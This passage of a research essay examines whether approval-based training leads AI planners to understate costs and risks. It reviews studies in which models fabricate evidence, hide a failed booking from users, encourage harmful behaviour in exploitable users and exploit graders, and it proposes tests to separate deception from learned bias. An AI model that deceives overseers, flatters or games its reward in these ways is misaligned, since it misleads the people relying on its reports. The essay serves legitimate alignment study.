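Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, reply that scope changes are a cause but not the root cause, since planners know they happen and keep allowing too little for them. They give more weight to optimism than the 2002 study did and describe delusion and deception as complementary explanations. They also quote a planner who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high figures reduced the chance of national funding. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking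 ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, reject the optimism explanation too, arguing that the data behind it don't withstand scrutiny.

The dispute depends partly on which estimate researchers use. Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish projects through successive national plans in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* and found that most of the cost increase came before construction. Costs rose by only 7% on average between the go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the earlier increase.

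Eliasson traces the problem to early commitment. Swedish governments rarely drop a project once it is in the national plan, even if its cost rises, so people who would benefit from a project have a reason to understate its cost before then. He thinks this incentive combines with real uncertainty about early designs. That seems the most balanced reading of the evidence. Incentives probably contribute to the overruns, but the overruns alone don't show how much.

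The 2002 study also speculates that strong incentives and weak penalties may have taught promoters that underestimating costs benefits them, and concludes that, if so, the underestimation must be intentional. That inference may be reasonable for people, but it is much weaker for a trained AI planner, because training can instil a rewarded habit without instilling any intention.

### Turner's distinction and Shah's reply

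In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner distinguished between using a grader to train an agent and making high grades the agent's goal. In the first case, designers might reward the agent whenever it touches a diamond, which strengthens whatever in the agent led to that behaviour. The agent might come to value diamonds, or something else, but it need not care about the reward or the grader. In the second case, which Turner calls grader-optimization, the agent looks for the plans the grader will rate most highly.

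He illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One cares about working hard at school, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so the second child benefits from fooling her.

Turner argues against designing agents like the second child. An agent whose goal is a high evaluation has a reason to search for plans that the grader overrates, even if the agent can see that they are bad. He is about 95% confident that developers won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent. He therefore recommends giving up on schemes that motivate an agent this way, including Christiano's approval-directed agents if they can choose from a rich set of actions. He thinks the danger should be modest when the agent has only a few options but serious when an action can be as expressive as three paragraphs of English, and most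 plan descriptions are longer than that.

The argument also implies that the optimizer's curse is worse when an agent aims at approval. In the example with three plans, the low estimates were accidents, and the manager happened to pick one. An agent that aims at approval searches for such errors, so the grader has to judge accurately every plan the agent can think of. Turner doesn't object to ordinary comparison, because someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best isn't searching for whatever plan they would rate highest.

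Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the alternative has similar problems. Suppose developers manage to give an AI the goal of making diamonds, and it finds a more efficient process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, so in searching for efficient processes it is also searching for weak points in its own concept of a diamond. More generally, if the values developers instil differ slightly from the ones they intended, the AI will look for outcomes that satisfy the instilled values but not the intended ones.

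In Shah's view, both designs leave people trying to strengthen a standard while the AI searches for its flaws. He also saw one advantage in using evaluations, which is that developers don't have to specify the right values beforehand. He reasoned that an evaluator who is unsure can favour plans that leave time to work out what they want. Shah claimed only that Turner's argument hadn't shown grader-optimization to be the worse design, not that it was the better one.

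A commenter defending Turner's position answered that an agent with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to widen the gap between its values and people's, while an agent that aims at grades has a reason to study the grader and exploit it. This seems right about the agent's motives, but Shah's point still matters for planners. If a company tries to train a planner to value accurate estimates, but the verdicts used in training favour low ones, the planner may learn a slightly wrong idea of accuracy.

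### How a slant develops without an aim

The example with three plans shows how this can happen. Every plan takes 100 hours, the planner's estimates are unbiased, and the manager chooses the plan with the lowest estimate from each set of three. The company then trains the next version of the planner to imitate the descriptions of the chosen plans. The estimates in those descriptions average 83 hours, so the new planner will tend to state about 83 hours for jobs that take 100.

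If the company repeats the process, the manager will choose among estimates that already centre on 83, with a smaller standard deviation of about 15. The lowest of three will then average about 70, so after two rounds the planner understates its costs by around 30%. This happens even though the planner has only imitated descriptions that people chose, and the manager has only chosen the plans that looked cheapest.

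The training has turned a selection effect into a learned bias. Before it, the planner's estimates were accurate on average, and only the approved ones were low. Afterwards, its estimates are low on average, including those the manager rejects.

Reinforcement learning differs in detail but pushes in the same direction, although the usual penalty for drift limits the effect. A planner can learn to state low figures without aiming at approval, just as the thermostat was not trying to earn points.

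This kind of slant is less worrying than deception in one respect, because the planner isn't looking for new ways to mislead the manager. But it can still cause the same outage, and it may be harder to notice because the planner's reasoning needn't contain any plan to deceive.

### Tests that tell the sources apart

Researchers can give an AI planner the same plan hundreds of times, change one detail of the situation, and compare the planner with an earlier version of itself. Nobody could run these experiments on a transport department.

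The most useful comparison is between the planner's estimates before and after approval training. Both versions should receive the same written plans with the estimates removed, because training may also have changed the plans the planner writes. If the average estimated risk of an outage falls from 9% to 5%, training has lowered the estimates, and researchers can tell this without knowing the true risk. To check that the approval reward caused the shift, they could train a third version the same way but with the verdicts shuffled at random.

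Honest optimism from earlier training would show up in both versions. The researchers have to include every estimate, approved or rejected, to rule out selection.

Evaluators can also vary whether approval is at stake. In one condition, they tell the planner that the manager will use its estimate to decide whether the migration goes ahead. In the other, they tell it that the manager has already approved the migration and needs the estimate to book staff. A lower estimate in the first condition suggests that the prospect of approval affects the figure.

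In a rough parallel from construction, Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that roads may have had smaller cost overruns than railways because much American road funding follows a formula, while rail projects more often have to compete for approval. But roads and railways differ in many other ways, whereas an AI planner can be tested on exactly the same plan with and without the need to win approval.

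A gap between the two conditions could arise without deception. If all the approval training involved descriptions written for a manager, the planner may have learned to give low figures only in that setting, much as someone might use a more cheerful tone in job applications without thinking about it.

Researchers could also show the same model its migration plan in a new conversation, present it as another team's work, and ask for the chance of an outage without mentioning approval. They need many estimates from each setting, because single estimates vary. If the estimates average 10% in the new conversation but 3% in the model's own plan descriptions, the model could have given a better estimate in those descriptions. If both average 3%, the cause could be honest optimism or a slant that has spread to everything the model writes about risk.

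The hardest distinction to draw is between a habitual slant and deception. One way to test for it is to change what the planner believes about the reviewer. Suppose its instructions describe a manager who distrusts cheap plans and usually approves generous budgets. A planner that sets its figures to win approval should then raise its stated cost, while one with a fixed habit of understating should keep its figures low, even though this now reduces its chance of approval.

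Researchers who study whether language models seek reward use a related method. They train a model on invented documents about what its graders prefer, then check whether its behaviour follows those preferences. With too little of this training, the model doesn't recall the invented facts while it works, and with too much it starts to produce text that resembles the documents. The training may also change the model in unintended ways. Putting the information in the instructions is easier, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested.

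Each source should produce a different pattern of results:

| Source | All estimates, including rejected plans | After approval training | Approval at stake | Asked separately | Reviewer said to prefer high budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Low | Little change | No gap | No gap | No change |
| Selection | Accurate on average | No change | No gap | No gap | No change |
| Learned slant | Low | Lower | Possible gap | Possible gap | Little change |
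| Deliberate deception | Low | Often lower | Gap | Gap | Stated cost rises |

Real planners will rarely fit one row exactly. The strongest evidence of deception would be that a planner gives a higher estimate when asked separately and also adjusts its stated figure to suit the reviewer. Either result alone can be explained without deception. For example, a planner might aim for approval and still believe its own figures. The same difficulty arises with models trained to persuade people, and one experiment has separated deception from hallucination in that setting.

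These comparisons need some adapting when the understatement doesn't involve a false number. To detect omissions, researchers can separately ask the planner to list everything that could go wrong with the migration, then count how many of the serious items appear in its plan description. For reshaped plans, they can ask what the migration will require from each department. If the answer includes 150 hours of finance staff time that the description left out, the planner could have told the manager about it.

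## Whether training on approval makes models more convincing than correct

Few researchers have run comparisons like these on a planner. There is more evidence on models that answer a question, write a program or argue a case for someone who then judges the result. In many of these tasks the researchers know the right answer, so they can measure separately how often the output is correct and how often people accept it. If approval training mainly improves presentation, acceptance should rise while correctness stays about the same.

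### Approval and correctness after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward measures what developers really want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of an individual evaluator with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model.

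For the database migration, the oracle reward would depend on the true risk and cost, and the human reward would be the manager's verdict. A reward model fitted to managers' verdicts shares the managers' weaknesses, so a planner that learns to exploit it may also mislead managers who took no part in its training.

Wen and colleagues tested this idea on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

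The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for them. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did.

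The researchers then trained small language models, with about seven billion parameters, on these rewards. To judge the results, they hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

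Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

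The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

On the questions, approval rose much less than the false positive rate. Evaluators also seem to have become less willing to accept correct answers, although the figures cover slightly different sets of questions. The training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is worse than making all answers a little more persuasive.

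The evaluators stayed careful: the readers used their full three minutes with either model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. The programming result comes from only ten people and has weaker statistical support.

### How wrong answers became convincing

The evaluators' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what had changed. When answering the questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The earlier inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense, while the later ones supported the chosen answer. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

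The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

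Some of these changes have close equivalents in a plan description. Quoting only the helpful passages is like leaving out the untested backup, and writing a complicated program is like writing a migration plan too long for the manager to follow.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. That would make sense if the RLHF model had learned a slant without any internal signal of deceit, though a detector can also fail on a new model for more ordinary reasons.

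### The missing stories

In 2026 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They had set out to build on the experiment and reproduced its pattern of rising training reward without better answers. But they noticed that each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

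They looked through the code and found that the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't check which answer was right, though it could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded good.

The model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut stories to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore mostly has to guess. A reward model without access to the story can't penalise a wrong guess, but training can still improve the argument the model gives for its answer.

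Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. The original language model, Llama 2, couldn't take in texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

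Because several things changed at once, they also ran the new setup with the old faults put back. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall, although it had with Llama 2. By their definition, reward hacking requires the training reward to rise while accuracy falls, so it had disappeared even without access to the stories.

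That definition is narrower than the original concern. Wen and colleagues worried about approval rising faster than correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. The run with the faults put back therefore doesn't show whether the newer model would have become more misleading to people.

The repeat is also limited to one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. It includes no new human study, so nobody knows what happened to the false positive rate. The remaining wrong answers could still have become more convincing.

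As a rough calculation, suppose evaluators had accepted wrong answers at the rates in the original study. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong and evaluators would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong and evaluators would accept about 20, even at the higher false positive rate of 70.2%. Evaluators would accept fewer wrong answers overall, but would be less likely to catch each one.

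The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, which remains the stronger half of the original evidence, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect.

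### Realistic limits and faulty training

The dispute is partly about what the experiment was meant to represent. Wen and colleagues presented it as ordinary RLHF, in contrast to studies that deliberately steer a model towards deception. Chandna and colleagues think its faults put it closer to those studies. They also point out that the paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward model had no access to them.

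Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate weak supervision, which they consider realistic because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. They added that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They think an effect can be more or less intentional, and they still describe this one as unintended.

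The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. Real reviewers often judge work they can't check, but no developer would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories it can't read. Even the reward model had less information than the evaluators it stood in for, who had the passage for three minutes.

Both sides accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues call this "clearly true" and say it has happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the original experiment shows much about the size of the effect in standard RLHF, where developers pay annotators to judge answers.

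Wen and colleagues' follow-up supports the same conclusion as the repeat. They trained the models on the oracle reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the ordinary training rewards. So whether training makes a model more accurate or merely more convincing seems to depend heavily on whether the grader can tell if the model's output is correct.

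The challenge is less reassuring for plans than it first appears. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reward model by giving it the story, but a manager judging the risk of an outage has no such text to consult. The manager is in much the same position as the reward model that was given only the argument.

The shortened stories also have an equivalent in planning. If the planner lacks the information to tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk, training can't make its estimate much more accurate, but it can still make the description more appealing. Giving the planner better information about past migrations would help only partly, because the manager would still have to recognise a good estimate to reward it.

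### Rewarding a prosecutor for convincing a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the listener can't check anything. It uses records of more than 1,200 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. Another plays the juror, who knows the charge but sees only what the prosecutor chooses to present.

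The prosecutor made its case over three rounds, and the juror gave a probability of guilt after each one. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small amount for following the required format. It was instructed to be honest, but the reward didn't depend on honesty.

After 100 training steps, the prosecutor had become much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who began with only a 10% belief in guilt, the smaller of the two main models raised that belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. It also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per game to more than six. In one trial, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the collection of trials ends in 1913.

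By the end of training, the prosecutor used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games against a neutral juror who began at 50%. This fits the migration model, in which an honest planner with a low chance of approval has less to lose by understating the risk. A sceptical manager who can't check the figures might therefore make the problem worse.

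The trained models also fabricated more on two tasks they had never trained on: persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice.

In an analysis of 8,800 games, the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in belief included fabrication, misrepresenting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Ordinary logical argument was also associated with success. The reward didn't favour dishonest tactics as such, but it couldn't distinguish them from honest ones.

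This experiment rewards persuasion directly, which RLHF does not. A model answering a question can gain approval by changing to the right answer, while the prosecutor has to argue for conviction even if the defendant looks innocent. A planner trained on approval falls between the two. It can gain approval by improving the plan, but once the plan is written, the planner gets a higher reward if the manager approves it, however risky the plan is.

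The juror was also unusually easy to fool, because its instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. Few managers would trust a plan that completely. The researchers acknowledge that a simulated juror may not react as a person would, and they tested only fairly small models. The increase from one fabrication to six is therefore a poor guide to how much a real planner would understate, though the direction of the change is informative.

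### Fabrications the model could not recognise

Wei and colleagues also asked whether the prosecutor knew that its claims were false. They count a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support the claim but presents it anyway, and as hallucination if it doesn't recognise this. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each one was true.

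The researchers questioned the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence but not the earlier argument. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to the false claim, and then the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the record.

Invented claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false. But when the researchers showed the same claims to models from different stages of training, the later models accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked directly.

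Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contribute. The answers to direct questions support this best, because a model that has the evidence and no case to win has little reason to defend a false claim. The answers during the trial are more ambiguous, since a prosecutor that would deceive the juror might also deceive the judge.

If a planner's low estimates spread in the same way, asking it again in a separate conversation would not expose them.

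### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor model definitions of 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, and in some runs also trained it first on examples of clean arguments. Both steps reduced misconduct at the start, but it returned as training on the juror's belief continued. In some cases, the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning, then used them in its argument.

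Teaching the model to recognise fabrications also helped little. It learned to spot them almost perfectly but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. This is evidence that better estimates alone would not eliminate understatement, because a planner may recognise a bad estimate and still write one if the reward favours it.

Changing the reward worked better. A separate model read each argument and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every type of forbidden tactic it found, so using three types would cancel the largest possible gain from the stubborn juror. After 200 steps, the number of forbidden tactics per game had fallen by more than half. The prosecutor still became more persuasive, but the juror's change in belief grew by only about a quarter.

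The best results came from combining the written rules, the penalty and early training on clean arguments from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This combination cut forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, and both kept more of their persuasiveness than with the penalty alone. In all these runs, distortions of fact were harder to remove than pressure tactics.

The penalty corresponds to L in the migration model, and it worked because the model that imposed it could compare each argument with the full list of evidence. In a small check, human reviewers agreed with that model's judgements 95% of the time. A company that wanted to penalise understatement would need a similarly reliable record of the facts about its plans.

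### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for a thumbs-up from simulated users and measured how often the models behaved harmfully or deceptively. Carroll, a lead author, later helped to challenge the first experiment.

In one task the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Mentioning the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove bad examples from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model talked more users out of booking.

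One experiment used a therapy task in which only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly registered the change. A planner that knows which manager will review its plan could adapt in the same way, and an average across all managers might hide this.

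The researchers designed how the simulated users reacted, so the study can't show how common such behaviour would be in practice. But its findings don't depend on the faults in the QuALITY experiment, because the model had information that the booking had failed and could have said so.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

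OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become overly supportive but disingenuous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had said before the release that the model seemed off, but favourable results from user trials outweighed their doubts.

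This is the clearest case from a widely used product, though it isn't an experiment. OpenAI released several changes together, so nobody can say how much the new reward contributed, and the company didn't report accuracy before and after the changes. The favourable trials are also a warning, because a developer that uses approval both to train and to test a system may mistake flattery for improvement.

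### Persuasion and factual accuracy

Two other studies measured factual accuracy directly and found smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models to imitate the winners. Another model then checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

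The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation in one model's social media posts was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Misrepresentation in the same model's sales pitches rose by up to 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, while its sales hardly improved. The other model's rate of disinformation on social media fell after training, from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

The measures got worse in nine of ten combinations of model and problem. The exception shows that training on an audience's preferences doesn't always favour falsehood. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time in the one case El and Zou tested with them, so the gain in appeal wasn't limited to simulated audiences.

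In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models and report their opinions before and after. They built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the system generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest score.

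For two open models, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The method did not retrain the model that wrote the replies, so these figures measure the effect of selection alone. Training could probably change the replies more, for better or worse.

The researchers also trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The result seems to conflict with the example of a planner that imitates approved descriptions and learns to state ever lower costs. This may be because the planner imitates its own approved estimates, whereas the persuasive conversations came from a range of models, some stronger than the ones being trained.

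Hackenburg and colleagues found that replies with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. When they told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of including more claims.

This suggests that approval could reward a planner for detail in general. A migration plan with twenty specific figures may look better prepared than one with five, but the planner may have a sound basis for only five of the twenty. The plan's stated risk could then be too low because it rests on guesses, even if the reviewer never showed a preference for a low number.

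## What is known about plans, estimates and stated confidence

### Training on the text of a plan

The models in those experiments learned to answer questions, write programs or persuade people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write research plans. The team, based mainly at Meta, took research goals from published papers, had the model plan how to reach them, and rewarded it based on another model's grades, without carrying out any of the plans.

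To build the training set, one language model read each paper and wrote a research goal with a list of requirements for a good plan. A second model cut the list to ten. For example, one goal was to design a system that rewrites software documentation so that language models can use it better, and one requirement was that the system determine automatically when to stop revising.

The planner received the goal but not the list. The grader received both, along with a summary of the paper's own solution. The grader was a frozen copy of the planner from before training, so its only advantage was this extra information. Goel and colleagues reasoned that checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan.

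The grader also applied seven general guidelines to the part of the plan that dealt with each requirement. That part had to cover the requirement fully, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, be efficient in cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. A requirement failed if its part of the plan violated any of these guidelines. The reward was the share of requirements that passed.

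For "Cost and effort efficient", the grader judged whether a solution needing less work or fewer resources would do equally well. For "No overlooked flaws", the grader judged whether that part of the plan had an important weakness it didn't address. Both judgments depend on what the grader can notice, so a flaw that the planner and the grader both miss doesn't lower the reward.

In early runs the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is likely to mention more of the requirements, and models used as graders tend to favour longer text anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore deducted a point from any plan over 750 words, but let the planner reason at any length before writing. They also found the grader too lenient until they told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

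### Preferred plans that looked less efficient

To check the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans a model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The trained model's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 72.5% on soundness. But they won 43.7% on how clear they were to execute and 36.4% on feasibility, which the instructions defined as having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity.

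Preferring a plan doesn't show that it is accurate. In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts also predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but nobody ran the experiments to check. When Balepur and colleagues had people follow the plans they were judging, their preferences were only slightly better than chance at predicting which plan would help.

The study's grades for cost are the most relevant here. As training went on, the training grader gave the plans rising grades for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model whose grades didn't feed into the reward, gave them falling ones. On average, three stronger models also graded the trained planner below the original on this guideline.

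This is probably the closest published result to the understatement argument. The plans became more wasteful according to the stronger judges, but less wasteful according to the reviewer that supplied the reward. The planner didn't have to estimate costs, so no false number was involved. But the stronger judges also only read the plans, so their grades are opinions about cost rather than measurements of it.

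The plans were also marked down less often for overlooked flaws as training continued. The planner may have thought of more problems, or its remaining mistakes may have been harder to see. The stronger judges agreed only weakly with each other on this guideline, and the flaws the judges missed can't be counted without carrying out the plans.

After about 120 training steps, the training grader's overall scores kept rising, but those from Claude, the other grader, didn't. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the training grader to overrate them. They used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never judged the later plans. They also point out that a developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to use as a check and would need human experts instead.

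Listing cost among the criteria doesn't seem to have been enough. In a side experiment with a smaller planner, model judges compared the full method with a version that used the specific requirements but none of the seven guidelines. They preferred the full method's plans overall in 69.1% of comparisons, but on feasibility in only 28.6%. The full version had trained for twice as many steps, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a cost criterion probably has little effect if the grader can't judge cost.

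### Requirements that repeat the question

In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify another way for a plan to score well without being good. They gave a language model each research goal with its list of requirements and asked which requirements could be inferred from the goal alone. In two of the datasets that Goel and colleagues released, the model judged that 31.29% of requirements could be inferred for machine-learning papers and 34.10% for papers from a range of sciences. Wang and colleagues argue that a planner could therefore raise its reward by paraphrasing the research goal.

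Suppose the company asks for a migration that loses no records, and the reviewer checks whether the plan prevents such losses. The planner could just restate the request as a promise by writing that the migration will preserve every record. A careless reviewer would accept this, and the plan's stated risk would fall without any extra work on backups.

Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.73% in their own dataset. They wrote each question from a paper's aims and background, and took the reference answer for grading from its methods and experiments.

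They measured an opportunity for paraphrase but didn't show a trained model using it. Some overlap is also reasonable, since a plan should respect the stated constraints. Goel and colleagues instructed the grader not to accept a claim to have handled something unless the plan explained how, which should block simple paraphrase if the grader applies the rule well.

### Research ideas before and after the work

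Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a proposed project on language models. An AI agent had written 24 of the proposals and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and each wrote a short paper about the results. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then scored the finished projects.

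The ideas already had scores from an earlier study, in which similar reviewers had read only the proposals:

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, 4.7 | 4.9, 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7, 3.9 | 4.4, 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, 4.1 | 4.8, 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4, 3.4 | 4.6, 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. With so few projects, their lower final scores could be due to chance, but their larger fall in scores is statistically significant. The optimizer's curse isn't an obvious explanation, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than picking the ones reviewers liked best.

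Reviewers who read only the proposals almost entirely overlooked how many resources the work would need. This mattered more for the AI ideas, which were less realistic in scope even though the instructions asked for projects that would fit into three months. To save time and money, the researchers replaced proposed studies with human raters with automatic scoring in six of the AI ideas, a change that none of the human ideas needed.

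One AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. The promise of a human study had raised the proposal's score, but its cost only became clear when someone had to pay for it. However, leaving out all six projects with unaffordable studies didn't change the main result, so such studies explain only a small part of the gap.

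The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers had not trained on approval of research ideas, so the study is not evidence that approval training creates such a gap. It does suggest that a developer who used the first set of scores as rewards would have reinforced proposals like the one with the native speakers.

### Reward models and confident wording

The second premise is that stating a higher risk makes approval less likely. Researchers have tested something close to this by changing how confident an answer sounds and checking how a reward model scores it.

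*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how a reward model scores plain statements, statements that express certainty and statements that express doubt. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. In the human ratings in the model's training data, people were similarly biased against expressions of doubt, but they didn't particularly favour expressions of certainty.

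For a planner, this would favour leaving out a warning over adding a claim of certainty. "We will switch over on Sunday night" would probably score better than either the same sentence ending "though this could cause an outage" or "We will certainly switch over on Sunday night". The planner would then understate risk by omission rather than by giving a false number.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a more direct test. The researchers added confidence scores to answers that people had already chosen or rejected. When two copies of an answer differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected the answer.

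A planner that states 90% confidence in its plan is in effect stating a 10% risk of failure, so this is fairly good evidence for the second premise when a reward model reviews the plan. It is weaker evidence when the reviewer is an engineering manager or a newer reward model. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF in general teaches models to sound certain, but the argument is conceptual and the paper contains no new measurements.

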